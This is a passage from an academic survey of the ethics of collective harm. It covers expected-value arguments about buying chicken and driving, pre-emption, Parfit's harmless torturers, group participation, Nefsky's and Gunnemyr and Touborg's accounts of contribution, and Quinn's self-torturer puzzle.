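Hedden also thinks chicken buyers know much less than Richard's customers. They may know that buffers exist, but they have little idea where the thresholds are or how many others will buy chicken. Chappell adds, in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), that buffers make the chance tiny only if demand is stable or predictable. Someone considering giving up meat for moral reasons should be quite unsure how many others are about to do the same.

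Barrett and Raskoff reply that you can know two numbers are far apart without knowing either of them. A shop bases its order on a forecast of demand, and it may change its plans only when the forecast is badly wrong. If its forecasts are usually good, then sales will usually be far from the point where the order changes, wherever that point is. Hedden had considered this possibility but saw little reason to expect it in an industry with many independent producers, none of whom controls total production.

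Isaacs, Lerner and Russell give a better reply in *Counting Your Chickens* (2022), which starts from what happens when many people buy more chicken. They concede that the chance of triggering an order for N birds may be far from 1/N. But economists have estimated that US production rises by about 0.76 chickens for each additional chicken bought. The figure is below one because extra demand raises the price, which deters some other buyers. A million additional purchases in a week should therefore lead farms to raise about 760,000 more chickens.

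If your purchase has almost no expected effect, some of those million purchases must have a much larger one. Yet a million purchases spread across the country come to fewer than three per supermarket, and the average supermarket sells the meat of more than a thousand chickens a week. It would be strange if two more people buying chicken at the same shop could raise your purchase's expected effect from almost nothing to a large one.

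This is a problem for anyone who thinks that most real shops resemble the one with a 1-in-50,000 chance. If all shops did, a million lost sales spread thinly across them would save only about 10,000 birds. Barrett and Raskoff object that 0.76 is an average, not an estimate of what one purchase does. This is a fair criticism of anyone who reads it as an individual effect, but Isaacs and colleagues use it only as an average. They connect it to the single purchase through their comparison between supermarkets.

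Isaacs and colleagues also argue from uncertainty. Production may respond to demand in large, widely spaced jumps, but buyers don't know how close the country is to the next one. They calculate that if you are 95 per cent confident that Americans will eat between 9.58 and 9.62 billion chickens this year, your purchase has an expected effect of at least 0.68 birds. This assumes that where the jumps fall doesn't depend on how many chickens people actually buy. That assumption would be false if shops set their orders by accurate forecasts, so the comparison between supermarkets is the stronger argument.

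Waste by itself doesn't help the critics either. Isaacs and colleagues compare a shop that orders exactly as many chickens as it expects to sell with one that always orders a thousand more. The second shop throws away more meat, but its orders rise and fall with sales in the same way. The possibility that some order changes never reach the farm also doesn't help the critics. If only one order change in ten reached the wholesaler, and only one in ten of those reached the farm, a single purchase would have a hundredth of its normal effect. But the effect of a million purchases would shrink by the same proportion, and the market data show that large changes in demand do reach the farms.

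Budolfson was right that nobody can work out the effect of a purchase just from the existence of thresholds. But for chicken in an ordinary market, the expected effect is probably a substantial fraction of a bird. Elections are different, because voters can tell from opinion polls roughly how far they are from the threshold. In a landslide, a voter is in much the same position as Richard's customers.

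### When someone else would do it anyway

An act can also make no difference because someone else would otherwise have caused the same harm, which philosophers call pre-emption. Kagan's fiftieth customer is an example, since the fifty-first would have triggered the order instead. Expected value can handle this case because the fiftieth customer had no way of knowing that anyone else would come.

Climate change is a harder case. Suppose your car trip takes greenhouse gases past a level that leads to worse floods. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, discusses Budolfson's argument that you still made no difference, because other people's emissions would have passed that level an imperceptible moment later. Broome (2019), in *Against Denialism*, holds that each person's emissions certainly do expected harm. He argues that the atmosphere is chaotic, so even a tiny difference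 in timing can change where a storm forms or how severe it is. Nefsky replies that such a difference is just as likely to prevent a bad storm as to cause one, so the chances cancel out.

Nefsky finds a better answer in the possibility that global emissions will peak and then fall. If they peaked exactly at a threshold, no later emissions would have crossed it anyway, so every earlier car trip would have made a difference. That would be an enormous coincidence. Its probability isn't zero, but it is much less clear whether it is high enough for the expected harm to outweigh the pleasure of a drive.

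In other cases the probability of making a difference is exactly zero. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, uses an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. George is a chemist who thinks that nobody should develop chemical weapons. A laboratory offers him a job developing them, and he knows that if he refuses, another chemist will accept and do equivalent work. His excuse is the one Glover gave to his scientist, and we can write it as a calculation:

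Expected harm of accepting = (chance of the harm if he accepts − chance of the harm if he refuses) × size of the harm

The two chances are equal, so the expected harm is zero however terrible the weapons are. A larger order could make up for a chicken buyer's small chance of triggering it, but no amount of harm can make up for a chance of zero. Venkatesh therefore holds that expected value cannot remove cases of pre-emption, even if Kagan is right that tiny contributions always have some chance of mattering. George's contribution isn't tiny, since he might develop a whole weapon by himself.

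If there were only a 90 per cent chance that someone else would take the job, a tenth of the harm would count against George's accepting it. But Venkatesh notes that other considerations might cancel this out. For instance, the rival chemist might pursue more dangerous research, or George might need the salary more.

Pre-emption is common in markets. If a clothing manufacturer treats its workers better and its costs rise, a harsher competitor may take its orders. Some countries limit carbon emissions by issuing a fixed number of permits, which firms can trade. If you buy fewer carbon-intensive products under such a scheme, your suppliers need fewer permits, and other firms can buy and use them. The replacement is only partial, because not all emissions require permits. Broome estimated that a drive in a large car does about a dollar's worth of expected harm. If half of those emissions would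 have happened anyway, the expected harm would be about fifty cents.

A consequentialist can accept that George may take the job, just as Kagan accepted that a fully informed customer may buy a chicken. This conclusion is uncomfortable because every chemist who could replace George has the same excuse, and together they produce the weapons. Venkatesh, who is sympathetic to act consequentialism, thinks its defenders should look for a way to revise the theory.

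### Hedden's counterexamples

Hedden defends expected value in ordinary cases, but he found two unusual kinds of case in which the standard argument fails.

The first involves infinitely many people, each with a switch. If only finitely many of them flip their switches, everyone spends eternity in heaven. If infinitely many do, everyone spends eternity in hell. No single person can cross the threshold between these outcomes, because adding one to a finite number never makes it infinite. Each person therefore has no chance of making things worse. Hedden is willing to let consequentialists permit flipping here, since he doubts that we have a settled judgment that it is wrong.

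The second kind has no threshold, because some outcomes are what philosophers call "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't exactly equally good. Suppose you can't rank a job in philosophy above or below a job in journalism. Adding $100 to the philosophy salary probably won't make that the better job, though it would if the two had been exactly equal.

Hedden imagines a torture machine with a series of switches. With no switches flipped, the victim feels a very slight throbbing pain. The first flip replaces it with a slightly stronger burning pain, the second with a still stronger throbbing pain, and so on. Each pain is more intense than the last but of a different kind, and Hedden stipulates that neighbouring pains are on a par. No flip makes the outcome worse, yet the final outcome is far worse than the first. Climate change may be partly like this, if a small increase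 in emissions helps some people and animals and harms others in ways that nobody can weigh exactly.

Hedden uses a rule called Prospectism to condemn flipping a switch on this machine. Under this rule, you consider every complete ranking of the outcomes that consistently fills in the missing comparisons. An act is permissible only if it has the highest expected value, or ties for it, on at least one of these rankings.

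Suppose there are a thousand switches and you have no idea how many of the other 999 people will flip theirs. Every total from 1 to 1,000 is equally likely if you flip yours, and every total from 0 to 999 if you don't. As in Elga's lottery, flipping just replaces a 1-in-1,000 chance of the slightest pain with an equal chance of the worst. The slightest pain is better on every ranking, so flipping is wrong, even though no single flip makes the victim worse off.

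The obvious objection is that you know your flip won't make things worse. The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield has defended a principle that would permit the flip: if you are certain that neither of two options will bring about more value than the other, you aren't required to choose either one. Suppose two prizes are on a par. Someone tosses a coin to decide which prize goes in which of two closed boxes, then puts five dollars on the left-hand box. Schoenfield's principle allows you to take either box, because you know that the left-hand prize plus five dollars won't be better than the other prize. According to Prospectism, you must take the left-hand box, because it gives you the same chance of each prize plus five dollars.

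Hedden doesn't claim to have settled this dispute, so his defence of consequentialism depends on Prospectism or something like it. It also depends on what you know. If you knew exactly how many other people would flip their switches, it could be permissible to flip yours even under Prospectism. If you had only a rough idea, the answer would depend on the details.

### What expected value can settle

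Expected value is a good way to judge the acts of people who might trigger a serious harm and can't tell how close they are to doing so. Most chicken buyers are in this position, and Kagan's polluting factory owners would be too if one extra molecule can make somebody ill. Expected value gives no grounds for condemning people who know that the threshold is far away, or who know, like George, that someone else is ready to take their place.

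The benefits to the people acting can also change the result. Nefsky imagines a single victim and a thousand torturers, each of whom gets a pleasant back massage for taking part. If each massage is worth more than the tiny harm its recipient can expect to do, every turn of the switch seems permissible by expected value. Chappell replies that the torturers then gain more in total than the victim loses, so the disagreement is about whether many small pleasures can outweigh one person's agony. This seems right, because the formula for n people yields the same result for the group as for each member, and anyone who dislikes that result should object to adding up the pleasures.

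Another of Nefsky's examples is harder to answer. Ms. Lavish drives her large car along a scenic highway for fun most Sundays and often flies away on holiday. Ms. Green lives in a tiny apartment and almost never drives, but she sometimes takes her old car to the woods to hike. Suppose one of Green's drives produces the same emissions as one of Lavish's and gives her as much pleasure. If their alternatives are also equally good, the two drives have the same expected value, so they must both be wrong or both be permissible.

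Nefsky finds both options implausible, because Lavish seems to be doing something wrong and Green doesn't. A consequentialist could say that Green also acts wrongly, but much less often. Nefsky would rather say that each has an obligation to keep her emissions low enough over time, which Green can meet even if she sometimes drives to the woods.

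## Can an act be wrong because of what a group does together?

If each of the two gunmen is certain that the other will fire, we can't condemn either of them on the basis of expected value. Parfit still thought that both act wrongly, and in *Reasons and Persons* he traced their excuse to the second of five mistakes in what he called moral mathematics. The mistake is to assume that if an act is right or wrong because of its effects, the only effects that count are those of that particular act.

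Parfit held instead that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts whose combined effect is to harm others. People may also have a duty to do something that benefits nobody by itself if it is one of a set of acts that together benefit others. Parfit applied this view to a case in which one person gives a victim poison that will kill him painfully within minutes, and a second person kills him painlessly before it works. The second killer takes a few minutes of the victim's life but spares him the pain. Neither killer therefore leaves him worse off than he would otherwise have been, although together they leave him dead.

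### Does the set do the harm?

Frank Jackson objected that the supposed mistake is a truism, because an act's effects are the effects of that particular act. He added that if one gunman doesn't shoot, the only change is that the other does all the killing, and consequentialists aren't supposed to care who does it.

Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics is Not About the Worth of Mere Participation*, thought that Parfit's examples survive these objections but that his explanation of them doesn't. To decide whether a single shot harms the victim, Parfit asked what would have happened without it if everything else had stayed the same. Petersson applied this test to the pair of shots. Without the pair, at least one gunman would not have fired, but the other might still have fired and killed the victim. By that test, the pair harms the victim no more than either shot does.

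Parfit used a different test for groups. Under this test, the group that together harms a victim is the smallest one whose members could have spared him by all acting differently. The two gunmen count as such a group. But Parfit then has to explain why belonging to the group makes a member's act wrong.

Petersson's own explanation is that each shot starts a process that will kill the victim unless something else kills him first. He calls this a causal tendency, meaning a process under way on this occasion, as when ice starts to give way under a skater, rather than the fact that shootings usually kill people. The tendency is an effect of the particular shot, and it counts against the shot even if the victim would have died anyway. The moral explanation therefore doesn't depend on the shot's membership in a set. Similarly, if a man eats poisonous salmon and has an unrelated brain haemorrhage,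 and either would have killed him at the same moment, both are bad for him even though neither is part of a group act.

When one gunman's bullet also saves a third person's life, Petersson accepts that firing is right if the gunman has no better option, but wrong if he could save that person without shooting the victim. This seems sensible, but it doesn't carry over directly to the torturers, because a single turn of the switch would never put anyone in agony by itself. For them, Petersson relies instead on the physical change that each turn makes, which brings the victim nearer to a pain he can feel.

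### Parfit's change of mind

By 1988 Parfit had decided that he was the one who had made the mistake. In his unfinished draft *What We Together Do*, he argued that nobody ever needs to appeal to the effects of what groups do (Parfit, 1988).

He first distinguished two senses of "right". An act is objectively right if it is what you ought to do given all the facts, and subjectively right if it is what you ought to do given what you have reason to believe. Suppose ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, and you don't know which. Closing the first floodgate saves all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B. Closing the second does the reverse, and closing the third saves nine either way. You should close the third, even though closing one of the other two would have saved all ten.

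Parfit now said that, in the objective sense, the gunmen act wrongly together but neither acts wrongly individually. He saw no contradiction in this, since people can be strong together though each is weak. Blame depends on the subjective sense. If the two men fired at the same moment by coincidence, each had good reason to think he was shortening a life. If they had agreed to fire, each acted wrongly in making the agreement, because it made the other likely to shoot. Even without an agreement, anyone who sees the slightest chance that enough others will hold back should hold back too, if doing so requires no sacrifice.

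This criticism does not apply to everyone. A polluter might have no bad motive and be certain that everyone else will pollute. If repairing his exhaust would be a pointless expense, an act consequentialist has no objection to his leaving it broken.

Parfit didn't put the torturers in this category, because he still believed that each turn makes the pain slightly worse. In his best argument against appealing to groups, a torturer invites his innocent nephew to press the button during the torturers' holiday. The nephew might find the machines already half primed, either by other torturers or by a short circuit caused by lightning. His press has the same effect on the victims either way, and Parfit thought that the moral objection to it was also the same. Similarly, it could not matter to a donor whether the water already in the cart came from other people or from rain.

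Parfit admitted that many people think the nephew does nothing wrong when he presses the button alone. Anyone who denies that pain can get worse without the victim noticing cannot accept Parfit's explanation of why the torturers act wrongly, so they still need something like the principle he gave up.

### The car and the airport

In *Against Sinnott-Armstrong*, Vance regards an imperceptible increase in pain as a contradiction in terms. He also thinks that one leisure drive does no harm. He estimates that it adds proportionally about as much to the atmosphere's greenhouse gases as one drop from an eye-dropper adds to a flood one metre deep and forty times the area of Vatican City.

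His argument against such drives starts from an example by Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who doubts that individuals have a duty to avoid them. Four people are pushing a car off a cliff with an innocent person trapped inside, though three would be enough. You join in, the car goes over and the person dies. Your push makes no difference, but it is plainly wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong says this is because you intend the death, whereas a Sunday driver intends no harm.

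Vance changed the case to remove the intention. The four people are pushing only for some light exercise, though they know that the car will go over. You are out jogging, see correctly that your help will make no difference, and join them for the same reason. This still seems wrong. Vance concludes that, other things being equal, you shouldn't do something that makes you a member of a group whose acts together cause harm, if:

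1. the harm is severe,
2. you intend it or at least foresee it, and
3. you would not suffer great harm by refraining.

Sinnott-Armstrong had rejected a broader principle because of another example. Everyone in an airport is talking so loudly that people can't hear the announcements, and some miss their flights. He tells a companion, loudly but not too loudly, that he wishes everyone would be quiet. He joins a group that is doing harm, but this hardly seems immoral when the others will go on talking anyway.

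Vance replies that we don't imagine anything very terrible happening in that airport. Suppose instead that staff are paging a courier, who is carrying a kidney to a dying patient, to tell her that her gate has changed. If she misses the announcement, she will miss her flight and the patient will die. Staff hand out leaflets explaining that the noise is likely to cause harm. You read yours, then loudly complain about the noise. Vance thinks you now act wrongly, and most people would probably agree.

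But the new details also mean that one person might make a difference after all. As far as someone holding that leaflet knows, staying silent might let the courier hear the page or lead others to do the same. Expected value could then explain the judgment without any principle about groups. If the noise is so great that one person's silence certainly won't help, it is less obvious that the remark is wrong.

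The limits on severity and foresight seem principled. Both matter throughout ethics, and Vance accepts that a duty weakens as the harm becomes milder or less certain. The limit on sacrifice is odder. We normally weigh a sacrifice against the good it does, but here it does no good, and Vance still requires it unless the person would suffer great harm. To someone who would be miserable without a large car, he replies that people have a duty to wean themselves off such desires. That reply is fair if driving the car is already objectionable. The three limits help to settle when a reason against joining a group is strong enough to make joining wrong, but they don't explain why there is such a reason.

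### Which group does an act belong to?

Vance's principle also needs to say who belongs to the group. Parfit's test works fairly well for the car. Five people are pushing, including you, and three are enough to kill the person inside, who therefore survives only if at least three stop. So any three of the five form a smallest group that could save the person by stopping. There are ten such groups, and each pusher belongs to six of them. We could say that belonging to any one of these groups is enough for membership.

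The torturers are a harder case. All thousand could have spared the victim by refusing. But if one more turn never makes a difference, the other 999 could also have spared him by refusing. By the same reasoning we can leave out another torturer, and then another, without ever reaching a smallest group. Parfit's test therefore cannot show that any torturer belongs to the group if his turn really makes no difference. Nefsky notes in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* that Parfit admitted in 1986 that his principles for picking out the group excluded the acts he meant to include. His 1988 draft concluded that the group must consist of those whose acts have real but imperceptible effects, which brings us back to judging single acts.

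Petersson reached a similar view by thinking about the collapse of the cod stock off Newfoundland. Each crew could say, perhaps correctly, that the cod would have disappeared just as quickly without its catch. We place a fisherman in the harmful group because his fishing had something to do with the collapse, not because of his profession or union membership. Likewise, we call a man a torturer because of what he does to the victim, so we can't use that label to show that his act contributed.

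The causal connection need not be detectable. Petersson borrows an example from Sven Ove Hansson, in which a company dumps waste that raises the rate of a common cancer from 10.0 to 10.5 per cent. The increase is within normal variation, so nobody can detect it. If the company hadn't first altered the chemical, the waste would have caused just as many cases of a very rare cancer, and investigators could have traced every one. Altering it hardly makes the dumping less wrong. But the cancer victims feel their illness. The example shows that a harm can be hard to trace, but it doesn't show that a single turn of the switch contributes to a harm.

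### Taking part and doing one's share

In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argued that you take part in a collective act if you intend to do your part in a shared project. You help your friends build a sandcastle if you fill a bucket to wet the sand, but not if you fill it to pour over someone's head. Kutz thought that people who take part are accountable for what the group does even if they made no difference. In one of his examples, one friend fetches the drinks for a picnic while another spreads the blanket over a flower bed. The friend who fetched the drinks may owe the gardener an apology.

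As Nefsky points out, however, that friend did nothing wrong, so this sort of accountability doesn't show that a torturer should have refused. Kutz could reply that a torturer, unlike the friend at the picnic, foresees the harm. But suppose someone turns the dial for fifty dollars, and only after satisfying himself that his turn won't affect the victim's pain. It isn't clear that he intends to do his part in a project of torture, because he thinks his turn contributes nothing to it. Most drivers and shoppers don't think of themselves as sharing a project either.

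Kutz sometimes allowed that people can do their part just by expressing support. Nefsky objects that a donor could then keep the pint and wear a T-shirt in favour of the rehydration project. A reason that wearing a T-shirt satisfies equally well doesn't explain why people should put water in the cart.

In 2020, Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren tried to avoid both difficulties. On their account, you take part, whatever your intentions, if you add to the physical quantity that causes the outcome when enough people add to it, such as the water in the cart. Nefsky tests this with two starving hikers beside a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars and gives no change. One passer-by has a five-dollar bill, another has a ten, and a third has only a quarter. Fifteen dollars buys three bars, and so does $15.25. The quarter would add to the money in the machine, but there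 seems to be no moral reason to put it in.

In Nefsky's other example, two villains are flooding a canal to drown a man who can't swim. You get into the water to rescue him, and your body raises the level by an amount too small to affect his chances. On Wieland and van Oeveren's account, you have joined the people who are drowning him. Wieland and van Oeveren can reply that the chance of saving his life outweighs this. Nefsky objects that raising the level in this way doesn't count against the rescue at all.

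Garrett Cullity proposed that these acts are wrong because they are unfair. If we as a group ought to relieve the thirsty men, I treat the others unfairly by leaving the work to them. Glover had dismissed this kind of argument. He pointed out that when two of eight people refuse to help push a car up a hill, the others have to push harder, but my staying at home on election day doesn't make voting harder for anyone else. Nefsky thinks this misses Cullity's point, since a person who keeps their pint of water enjoys something that the others gave up for a common duty.

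Her own objection is that a person's share of the work has to contribute something. In her example, one of the people pushing the car uphill, whom she calls Small, has the muscles of a two-year-old. His pushing won't move the car any faster or make it easier for anyone else, however many of them push. It seems silly to call this his fair share. And if fairness only requires that nobody keep more water than the others, a donor could satisfy it by pouring the pint on the ground.

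One might reply that Small is unusual, whereas the donors are all in the same position. If thousands of people like Small could move the car together, each would seem to be doing a fair share. Nefsky agrees, but she takes this as a sign that their pushes aren't useless, and thinks we need to explain why before we can talk about shares.

Non-consequentialists face much the same problem. A generous person gives water to the thirsty but doesn't waste it. Kantians can object to a policy of refusing to help people in need, because nobody could rationally want everyone to adopt it, but someone who keeps a pint of water is following that policy only if the pint would help.

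### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky's solution is to deny that an act must make a difference in order to help. As Fanciullo explains her account, an act that could be part of what causes an outcome can help to bring it about if three things are possible at the time:

1. The outcome may occur.
2. It may fail to occur.
3. It may fail to occur at least partly because there are too few acts of that kind.

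The third condition rules out some acts that play a causal role but are pointless. Suppose a driver finds that the previous driver has paid the parking meter until six o'clock, when parking becomes free. She adds more money anyway. An inspector later sees a time after six on the meter and doesn't give her a ticket. Her coins are part of the reason she doesn't get one, but she was never at risk of a ticket for lack of coins, so they didn't help. The donors' pints can help, because the men may go thirsty for lack of pints.

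The same conditions can apply to harm. While the torturers are still deciding, the victim may suffer agony or may escape it because too few of them press. Pressing the button could therefore help to cause the agony, even if no single press makes a difference. This gives a torturer a reason to refuse that does not depend on the hidden thresholds that Nefsky argued Kagan could not prove.

Fanciullo objects that the account depends too much on who or what makes the other contributions. If the other donors were replaced with one machine that would release either 9,999 pints or none, adding your pint would seem pointless, because no one would notice it in the first case and it wouldn't relieve anyone in the second. Yet the men may still go thirsty for lack of water. Nefsky could answer that her third condition concerns a lack of acts, and that machines don't act.

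Fanciullo imagines 9,999 machines, each as likely to release a pint as a donor was. If machines don't count, you have no reason to add your pint, though it has the same effect as before. You would have no reason even if everyone else on Earth were in the desert and would die without enough water. It is hard to believe that whether you have a reason to add your pint depends on whether the other pints come from machines or people.

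In Fanciullo's last case, the other people with water refuse to give any, but they are standing on a slippery floor and may fall and spill their pints into the cart. These accidents might count as acts of adding water, in which case Nefsky's account gives you a reason to add yours. He finds this reason less convincing than the one you have among willing donors. He suspects that your reason depends on whether the others are willing to contribute if enough people do.

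Parfit thought the opposite about rain in the cart. He seems right, at least if the reason to contribute comes from the men's thirst, because they benefit equally from water spilled by accident. Fanciullo admits that the spilling case only appeals to intuition. His machines are a more serious problem for Nefsky. She could count all contributions instead of only acts, but she would then have to explain why your pint is useless beside the single machine and useful beside the 9,999.

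### Making a harm more secure

Gunnemyr and Touborg (2022), in *Reasons for action*, accept Fanciullo's counterexamples and propose a different account. Roughly, you have a reason to do something if it makes a good outcome more secure. By the same reasoning, you have a reason not to make a harm more secure, or harder to prevent. In the car case, if only three people are pushing, any one of them can save the person inside by stopping. If four are pushing, two must stop, and if you join as the fifth, three must. Your push doesn't change whether the person dies, but it makes the death harder to prevent.

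The proposal comes from Touborg's theory of causation, which holds that a cause always makes its effect more secure. The proposal also applies to good outcomes. Two engineers at a nuclear plant notice the same fault, and at the same moment each presses a button that safely shuts down the reactor. Either press would have been enough, so neither made a difference. Gunnemyr and Touborg still think that both engineers had a reason to press.

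They support this with a principle of moral harmony: if everyone involved does what they have reason to do, the result will be the best one available to them. They add that when things go well but could have gone badly, at least one person must have done what they had reason to do. The engineers are in the same position as each other, so if either had a reason to press, both did, and the same is true of the donors.

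However, Parfit's 1988 draft gives sceptics a reason not to accept moral harmony. Two people who can't communicate must each choose A or B. It is best if both choose B, second best if both choose A, and bad if they choose differently. If both choose A, each has done the best he could given what the other did. Parfit therefore thought that each acts rightly in the objective sense, though together they could have done better. Anyone who agrees with him will not be persuaded by moral harmony that each donor has a reason to give.

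The security account doesn't need that principle, but it has to specify which possibilities count. If we hold fixed that the other four will push the car, the person inside has no chance of surviving, so your push can't reduce it. If we treat their choices as open, your push makes the death harder to prevent. Gunnemyr's thesis uses this difference to explain people's conflicting intuitions. He thinks the view that you do have a reason is often more correct, and he counts each flip of a switch as one of many causes of the victim's pain.

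This helps with the vending machine case. A quarter brings the total closer to the sixteen dollars needed for a fourth granola bar, but nobody there has any more money, so a fourth bar isn't a real possibility. The canal is a harder case for the account. Getting in brings the water very slightly closer to the drowning man's head, and he may or may not survive. A defender could insist that such a small rise doesn't make his death more secure, but would then have to explain why an equally unnoticeable turn of the switch is different.

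*Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* (*Philosophy and Public Affairs*, 2026) applies the security account to harms with no sharp threshold. For such harms, there may be no fact about whether a given total is harmful, or whether one contribution plays any causal role. The article argues that people still have a reason not to make the harm more secure, even if their act neither settles the outcome nor changes its probability in any straightforward way. Other considerations can outweigh this reason.

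Counting refusals suggests how this could work for the torturers. Wherever we draw the line between bearable pain and agony, keeping the victim below it would require one more torturer to refuse for each extra turn. We can know this without knowing which turn crosses the line, or even whether there is a fact about which one does. Gunnemyr and Touborg set aside the question of how strong the reason is.

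### Verdicts on the Harmless Torturers

The accounts differ most over what a torturer knows when he reaches his button. An early torturer presses while the others are still deciding, but the last one knows that the other 999 have already pressed and that the victims are in agony.

| What makes pressing wrong, or gives a reason against it | Early torturer | Last torturer |
|---|---|---|
| The small increase in pain from each turn | Wrong | Wrong |
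| Membership in a set of acts that together harm | Wrong, if the set includes his act | Wrong, if the set includes his act |
| Joining a group that does severe, foreseen harm, when refusing is cheap | Wrong, if he counts as a member | Wrong, if he counts as a member |
| Intending to do his part in the torture | Accountable, if he has that intention | Accountable, if he has that intention |
| Unfairness to those who refuse | Unfair only if most others refuse | No unfairness, since nobody refused |
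| Adding to the current | A reason to refuse | An equally strong reason to refuse |
| Helping to cause the agony | A reason to refuse | No reason of this kind |
| Making the agony more secure | A reason to refuse | A reason only if the others' choices still count as open |

Appeals to fairness lead to the least plausible conclusions. If all thousand men press their buttons, none of them has treated another torturer unfairly, and fairness among the torturers doesn't take the victims into account.

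Treating the early and last torturers exactly alike also seems wrong if single turns make no difference. Nefsky makes this point with a variation on the water cart in which a perfectly reliable machine fills whatever space the donors leave, so the men will get all the water they need whatever anyone does. There should be more reason to give a pint when the men's relief still depends on what people do, but on Wieland and van Oeveren's account the reason is the same in both cases. An appeal to helping explains the difference, and so does an appeal to security if the machine leaves no real possibility of thirst.

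Many people will still think that the last torturer should refuse. The accounts based on membership or intention seem to handle his case better, since he can avoid joining in torture even if he can't prevent any of it. Nefsky allows for such reasons, but not as a substitute for explaining how an act can help. That explanation also applies to the torturer of the Bad Old Days, who acts alone. As long as he might still stop, each turn he makes can help to bring about the agony, and the only later choices he has to consider are his own.

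## Where should someone stop when each further step seems worth taking?

A person can also do to himself what the torturer of the Bad Old Days did to his victim. Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined a man who wears a medical device that passes a weak electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week he may turn the dial up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it back down.

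At the start of each week, the self-torturer can try different settings before the dial goes back to where it was, so he knows what he is choosing. He can't feel any difference between one setting and the next, but setting 1,000 is so painful that he would give back all $10 million to return to 0. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, adds that the pain needn't be very intense at any moment for giving back the money to make sense, because the self-torturer will have the pain for the rest of his life.

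It's fairly clear that he should turn the dial several times, make a good deal of money and stop before the pain gets bad. It's hard to explain why, because wherever he stops, he could have had another $10,000 for a change he can't feel. White has a similar problem with a doughnut shop on the way to the train. One doughnut makes practically no difference to his weight or his bank balance, however many he has already eaten.

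### Preferences that run in a circle

The self-torturer prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. Philosophers call preferences like these cyclic. If he takes every step he prefers, he ends up at 1,000, which he likes less than where he started. He can't avoid this by choosing the setting he prefers to all others, because there isn't one. At any setting below 1,000 he would rather be one higher, and at 1,000 he would rather be at 0.

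Orthodox rational choice theory holds that a rational person's preferences can be matched to numbers, called utilities, with a higher number for whatever the person prefers. No utilities fit the self-torturer's preferences. Setting 1 would need a higher number than setting 0, setting 2 a higher one than setting 1, and so on, so setting 1,000 would have a higher number than setting 0, even though he prefers setting 0.

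Many theorists conclude that his preferences are irrational, partly because other people could exploit them. Suppose a dealer offers to reset the dial to 0 in return for all his winnings and a small fee. He would accept at setting 1,000, start turning the dial again the following week, and lose the fee each time he repeated the cycle.

Quinn thought that telling the man to get better preferences evaded the question, which was how he should act on the ones he has. His preferences also seem ordinary. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, compares him to a smoker who would always rather quit after the next cigarette than before it, but would rather quit now than never.

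### Is every turn worth $10,000?

Chappell's *Irrational Increments for the Self-Torturer* (2016) rejects the puzzle's assumption that each turn is worth taking on its own. Suppose that a hundred turns together aren't worth the money they bring. Then the average turn does more harm than good. If all the turns are alike, none is worth taking. Alternatively, the first few might be worthwhile, since $10,000 means more to a poor person than to a rich one, but then the later turns must be worse than average, and the hundredth is certainly not worth taking.

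The size of the payment can hide this. $10,000 sounds like a lot for a change that nobody can feel, but the change is permanent. Over forty years, the payment comes to about 68 cents a day.

Elson (2016), in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, gives a simple model of how a series of good bargains can turn into bad ones. Each payment adds 5 units of value, while the pain gets about a third worse with every setting. The numbers are arbitrary, and others that follow the same general pattern would work as well.

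| Setting | Value of the money | Cost of the pain | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 4.2 | 20.8 |
| 9 | 45 | 13.1 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 50 | 17.5 | 32.5 |
| 11 | 55 | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| 16 | 80 | 97.3 | −17.3 |

In this model, the man should stop at setting 10 because the next turn would bring him 5 more units of money but almost 6 more units of pain.

Real people can't measure their pain so exactly. Elson therefore expects a range of settings in which it is unclear whether the next turn is worth taking, and thinks the man should stop somewhere in that range. No setting inside the range is clearly better than another, but every setting outside it is clearly worse than some setting inside. On this view, the puzzle is a version of the paradox of the heap. It seems implausible that any particular turn is the one where the pain begins to outweigh the money, so we wrongly conclude that no turn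 is.

Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, reject this kind of answer because it treats a turn in the series like a turn offered by itself. They describe Barry, who has chronic back pain equal to that at one of the dial's settings. Trustworthy scientists offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will make his back worse by an amount he can't detect. It seems that Barry can rationally take the money, whatever his current level of pain. If so, the self-torturer's mistake must have something to do with the series he is in. Tenenbaum and Raffman hold that a rational self-torturer has to stop before the end, but may accept any one of the turns if it is the only one on offer. They call this principle Non-Segmentation.

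Barry's case is weaker than it looks because he has the self-torturer's pain without the winnings. $100,000 could transform his life, but it would do less for someone who already had millions. If Barry were also very rich, it would be less obvious that he should accept permanently worse pain for the money.

Tenenbaum and Raffman have a better example, which doesn't depend on changes too small to feel. Suppose that every cigarette has the same small, independent chance of causing lung cancer and gives the same pleasure. The smoker then faces the same choice each time, so orthodox theory implies that if one cigarette is worth the risk, so is the next, and the smoker should either never smoke or never stop. But it seems reasonable to smoke a few and then quit. A defender of the orthodox view could reply that if each pleasure is worth its risk, a lifetime of them is worth the total risk. Many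 people would find that hard to accept, much as they find it hard to believe that a thousand massages could outweigh one victim's agony.

For the dial, though, a version of Elga's lottery counts against Non-Segmentation. Suppose the self-torturer's ticket determines his permanent setting, and he receives $10,000 for every setting up to it. Whichever ticket he draws, the high lottery puts him one setting higher than the low lottery would and gives him $10,000 more, which is an improvement if each turn is worth taking by itself. But choosing the high lottery only replaces a small chance of setting 0 with an equal chance of setting 1,000, which he likes much less than setting 0 even with the money. Anyone who thinks each turn is worth taking by itself has to explain how the high lottery can be worse when every ticket in it is better.

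That makes it easier to believe that some turns are bad bargains. But Elson admits that his account doesn't explain what could justify refusing $10,000 to move between two settings that really feel the same. His model works best if each turn hurts slightly more, or if, as Kagan argued, at least some turns must feel different.

### Vague projects

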